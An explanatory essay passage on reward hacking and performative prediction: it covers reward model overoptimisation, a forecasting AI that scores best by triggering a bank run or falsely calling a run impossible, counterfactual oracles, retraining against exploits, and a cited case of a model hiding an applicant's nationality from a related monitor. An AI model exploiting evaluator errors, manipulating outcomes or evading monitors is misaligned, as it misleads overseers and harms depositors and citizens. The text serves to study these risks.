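If every forecast is equally reliable, shrinking keeps the plans in the same order, so it changes the city's expectations but not its choice. Shrinking can change the choice if some plans have better evidence than others. Suppose a well-studied plan has a forecast of 61 with s = 1. Its k is 0.5, so its estimate is 59.5, slightly higher than the estimate for the plan originally forecast at 65.

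The city has to estimate s from past forecasts of plans that nobody designed to fool this forecaster. Suppose the forecaster adds ten points for an empty promise of small classes. Few past plans made such a promise, so the mistake barely affects the estimate of s. But a system trained on the forecasts will learn to put the promise in every plan. An ordinary plan worth 58 then gets a forecast of 68, which shrinks to 60. That is still two points too high, and the error is larger if making the promise look real takes money from something useful.

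Training on the shrunken forecasts instead wouldn't help. Shrinking doesn't change the order of the plans, so the system would still get its highest reward for the empty promise.

### When training exploits a learned evaluator

The standard experiment on this problem is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers who use RLHF often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a chatbot to score well with it. To measure the damage from overoptimisation cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on its judgements, then trained a language model to score well with the second model. At first the language model's scores rose with both reward models, but with further optimisation its gold-standard score fell.

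For reinforcement learning, a simple formula describes the gold score's gain:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and d measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain is greatest at d = e^(α/β − 1). By the time d is e, or about 2.7, times as large, the formula puts the gain back at zero. This corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

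Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in the gold score because their gold model produced scores immediately. The proxy score, which training raises, doesn't show where that peak is. A city whose gold standard is how children turn out at thirty would have to decide when to stop training before it could measure that outcome.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern, described by much the same formula, in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for these methods' tendency to produce longer answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

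Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that such a penalty mainly slowed training. Runs with and without it showed similar kinds of hacking once they reached similar rewards. Rewarding several qualities at once delayed the hacking and made it milder, but it still returned with long enough training, so the paper recommends stopping early.

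More training data for the evaluator should also help, but nobody has a good rule for predicting how much it helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. Such a law would help developers judge how much protection each round of retraining adds.

Developers are replacing larger parts of AI systems' training environments with predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what a computer terminal or search engine would return, so that other systems can train on its predictions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system against simulated users. The trained system raised the simulated users' engagement over ten rounds more than a system that imitated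 past behaviour did. This gain was measured in the simulator, and real users may react differently. The paper attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to chance or unobserved circumstances, and more training won't remove those errors.

AI agents can also use predictions to check an action before taking it, but this doesn't yet work well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose at each step between acting and first trying the action in a simulator. The agents made poor use of this option.

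### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also become more accurate by changing the outcome it predicts. A published forecast that a pension scheme will be insolvent in 2060 may persuade young workers to leave it, which makes insolvency more likely. Researchers call a forecast performative if announcing it changes the chance of the event. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats such a forecast as a direct cause of the outcome. The usual guarantee of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's early paper on scoring rules, published in 1956, stated this assumption explicitly.

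Suppose an AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it announces less than 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 20%. If it announces more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be accurate once announced. Their expected Brier scores are

- 20%: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16
- 95%: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

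The system therefore gets its best score by causing the run. Its forecast would be correct, so nobody could accuse it of lying. Training on the scores of its published forecasts would reward causing the run even if the system intended no harm.

Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of performative prediction in 2020. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that they looked for "performative stability", in which predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them. The bank has two stable outcomes, one with a run and one without, and stability alone gives no reason to prefer the one without.

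The forecast with the best expected score can be inaccurate. Suppose depositors react more gradually, so that the chance of a run is 20% plus half of whatever the system announces. An announcement of 40% is accurate, because it makes the chance 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. An announcement of 0% leaves the chance at 20%, but its expected score is 0.20, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The system therefore scores better by claiming that a run is impossible than by forecasting accurately.

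*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. When a forecast affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster will believe once the report is public. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can find scoring rules that bring the best report as close as desired to an accurate one, as long as the forecast's influence is limited. The paper proves that this is impossible for questions with three or more possible answers.

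In a model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a simple class of scoring rules that doesn't reward experts for manipulating the world. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, lists another remedy, which is to make forecasters compete. If two equally well-informed forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, neither gains by causing an easily predicted bank run, because it raises both scores equally.

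Checking accuracy afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can pass very demanding calibration tests on outcomes its forecasts helped produce and still have the worst possible average loss. In the bank example, depositors would prefer the accurate forecast with the worse score.

### An answer that nobody reads

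Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to cause the run. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. In the design described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. In symbols, its reward is

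I × score,

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers count, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A hidden forecast can't frighten depositors. If the chance of a run is 20% when the system announces nothing, the oracle will answer 20%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same explanation in terms of causes, since the world in which people read the answer has no effect on the reward.

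The design makes training slow. If the oracle hides 1% of its answers, it needs 5,000 questions on average to get 50 scores, and its users get no forecast for those 50. For a question about children's lives at thirty, the answer has to stay hidden for 25 years.

Another problem is that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its forecast, while most users want to know what will happen if they act on it. Its forecasts can still be useful as warnings. If it predicts that a flood will kill 300 people, the town can evacuate and prevent the deaths. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that forecasts of risks ought to be self-defeating in this way. But the oracle is less useful to a city deciding on a preschool plan. If the council would reject the plan without seeing the forecast, the oracle predicts what will happen without preschool. The city could ask only about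 cases in which the council approves the plan, but that brings back decision selection bias unless the city also makes some decisions at random.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the answer is hidden from users only in the oracle's internal model of the world. Users can read every answer, but there are no real observations of what would have happened if they hadn't read it, so errors in the internal model may go unnoticed.

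### Retraining against optimisation

If optimisation exploits a forecaster's errors, the obvious remedy is to retrain the forecaster whenever outcomes reveal those errors. Whether retraining works depends on how fast outcomes arrive and how fast the plans change.

Suppose a system that writes plans finds one new way to fool the forecaster each month, and each trick works until an outcome exposes it. About two tricks will be in use at any time if outcomes take two months, and about 300 if they take 25 years. If developers also replace the system twice a year, they will have used 50 versions before they learn how the first version's plans turned out, and the data will describe a kind of plan that is no longer written.

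Advocates of forecasts can reply that developers needn't wait for outcomes to correct a forecaster. Suppose that careful readers, human or AI, recognise nine out of ten tricks within a month, and developers correct the forecaster at once. The average number of tricks in use falls from 300 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 300, or about 31. Developers can also pay people to attack the forecaster before anyone relies on it, and correcting one trick may rule out a whole family of similar ones. The forecaster can improve its general skill on thousands of questions that resolve within weeks. A city can also limit optimisation by choosing among a few human-written plans.

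But nearly all of the 31 remaining tricks are impossible to recognise without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria to multiply. Similarly, if developers correct every obvious mistake in a forecaster, an optimiser may have only the subtle ones left to exploit. Questions that resolve in weeks may not expose these mistakes, because an error about what makes adults thrive may have no effect on forecasts of next month's oil price.

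On this view, Goodhart's law still applies when the city rewards a forecast instead of test scores, but the flaws are now in the forecaster's judgement. Everyone knows that test scores are an imperfect measure, whereas a forecaster's flaws are harder to see, and the forecaster may have an impressive record.

Neither argument is decisive, because the experiments so far have used outcomes that researchers could check within minutes. They show that optimisation finds a forecaster's errors, but not how many of those errors careful readers would have caught first. When real results arrive quickly, as they do for a recommendation system, retraining has a fair chance of correcting the forecaster's errors in time. For outcomes 25 years away, the advocates' case depends almost entirely on how many ways of exploiting the forecaster people can recognise in advance.

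### When related models propose, forecast and judge

A city might use one AI system to write plans, another to forecast their effects and a third to check the forecasts. If these systems are related language models, they can make the same mistakes, so they may not act as three separate safeguards.

If three checkers each miss 10% of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of bad plans will get past all three. But suppose each still misses 10%, and half of those misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Then about 5% of bad plans will get past all three, fifty times as many, and adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot would hardly reduce that.

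These figures are for plans that nobody designed to exploit the forecaster's blind spot. Training a plan-writing system on the forecasts would push it towards plans in that blind spot, because they earn a high reward despite being bad. A system built on the same model as the forecaster may find them sooner, because the wording it tends to produce may also be wording that the forecaster tends to rate highly.

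Existing experiments often use related models for different roles. In RLHS, one language model both simulated the outcomes and rated the advice. RLHS still did far better than early ratings when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so shared errors didn't prevent the method from working there. But a model is unlikely to make serious systematic errors about whether a television meets a stated requirement. In MONA's loan task, the model that hid the applicant's nationality and the monitor looking for it were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the monitor almost never objected.

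Using different models should reduce the overlap. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a paper on imitating individual users more faithfully, collects feedback from several simulators built on different models. A developer could also keep one forecaster out of training. If the plans' scores keep rising on the forecaster that supplies the reward but not on the separate one, the system is probably exploiting errors. The developer should then stop training rather than add the second forecaster to the reward, because the system would then be optimising for that forecaster too. This comparison will miss errors that both forecasters share, because their scores will rise together.
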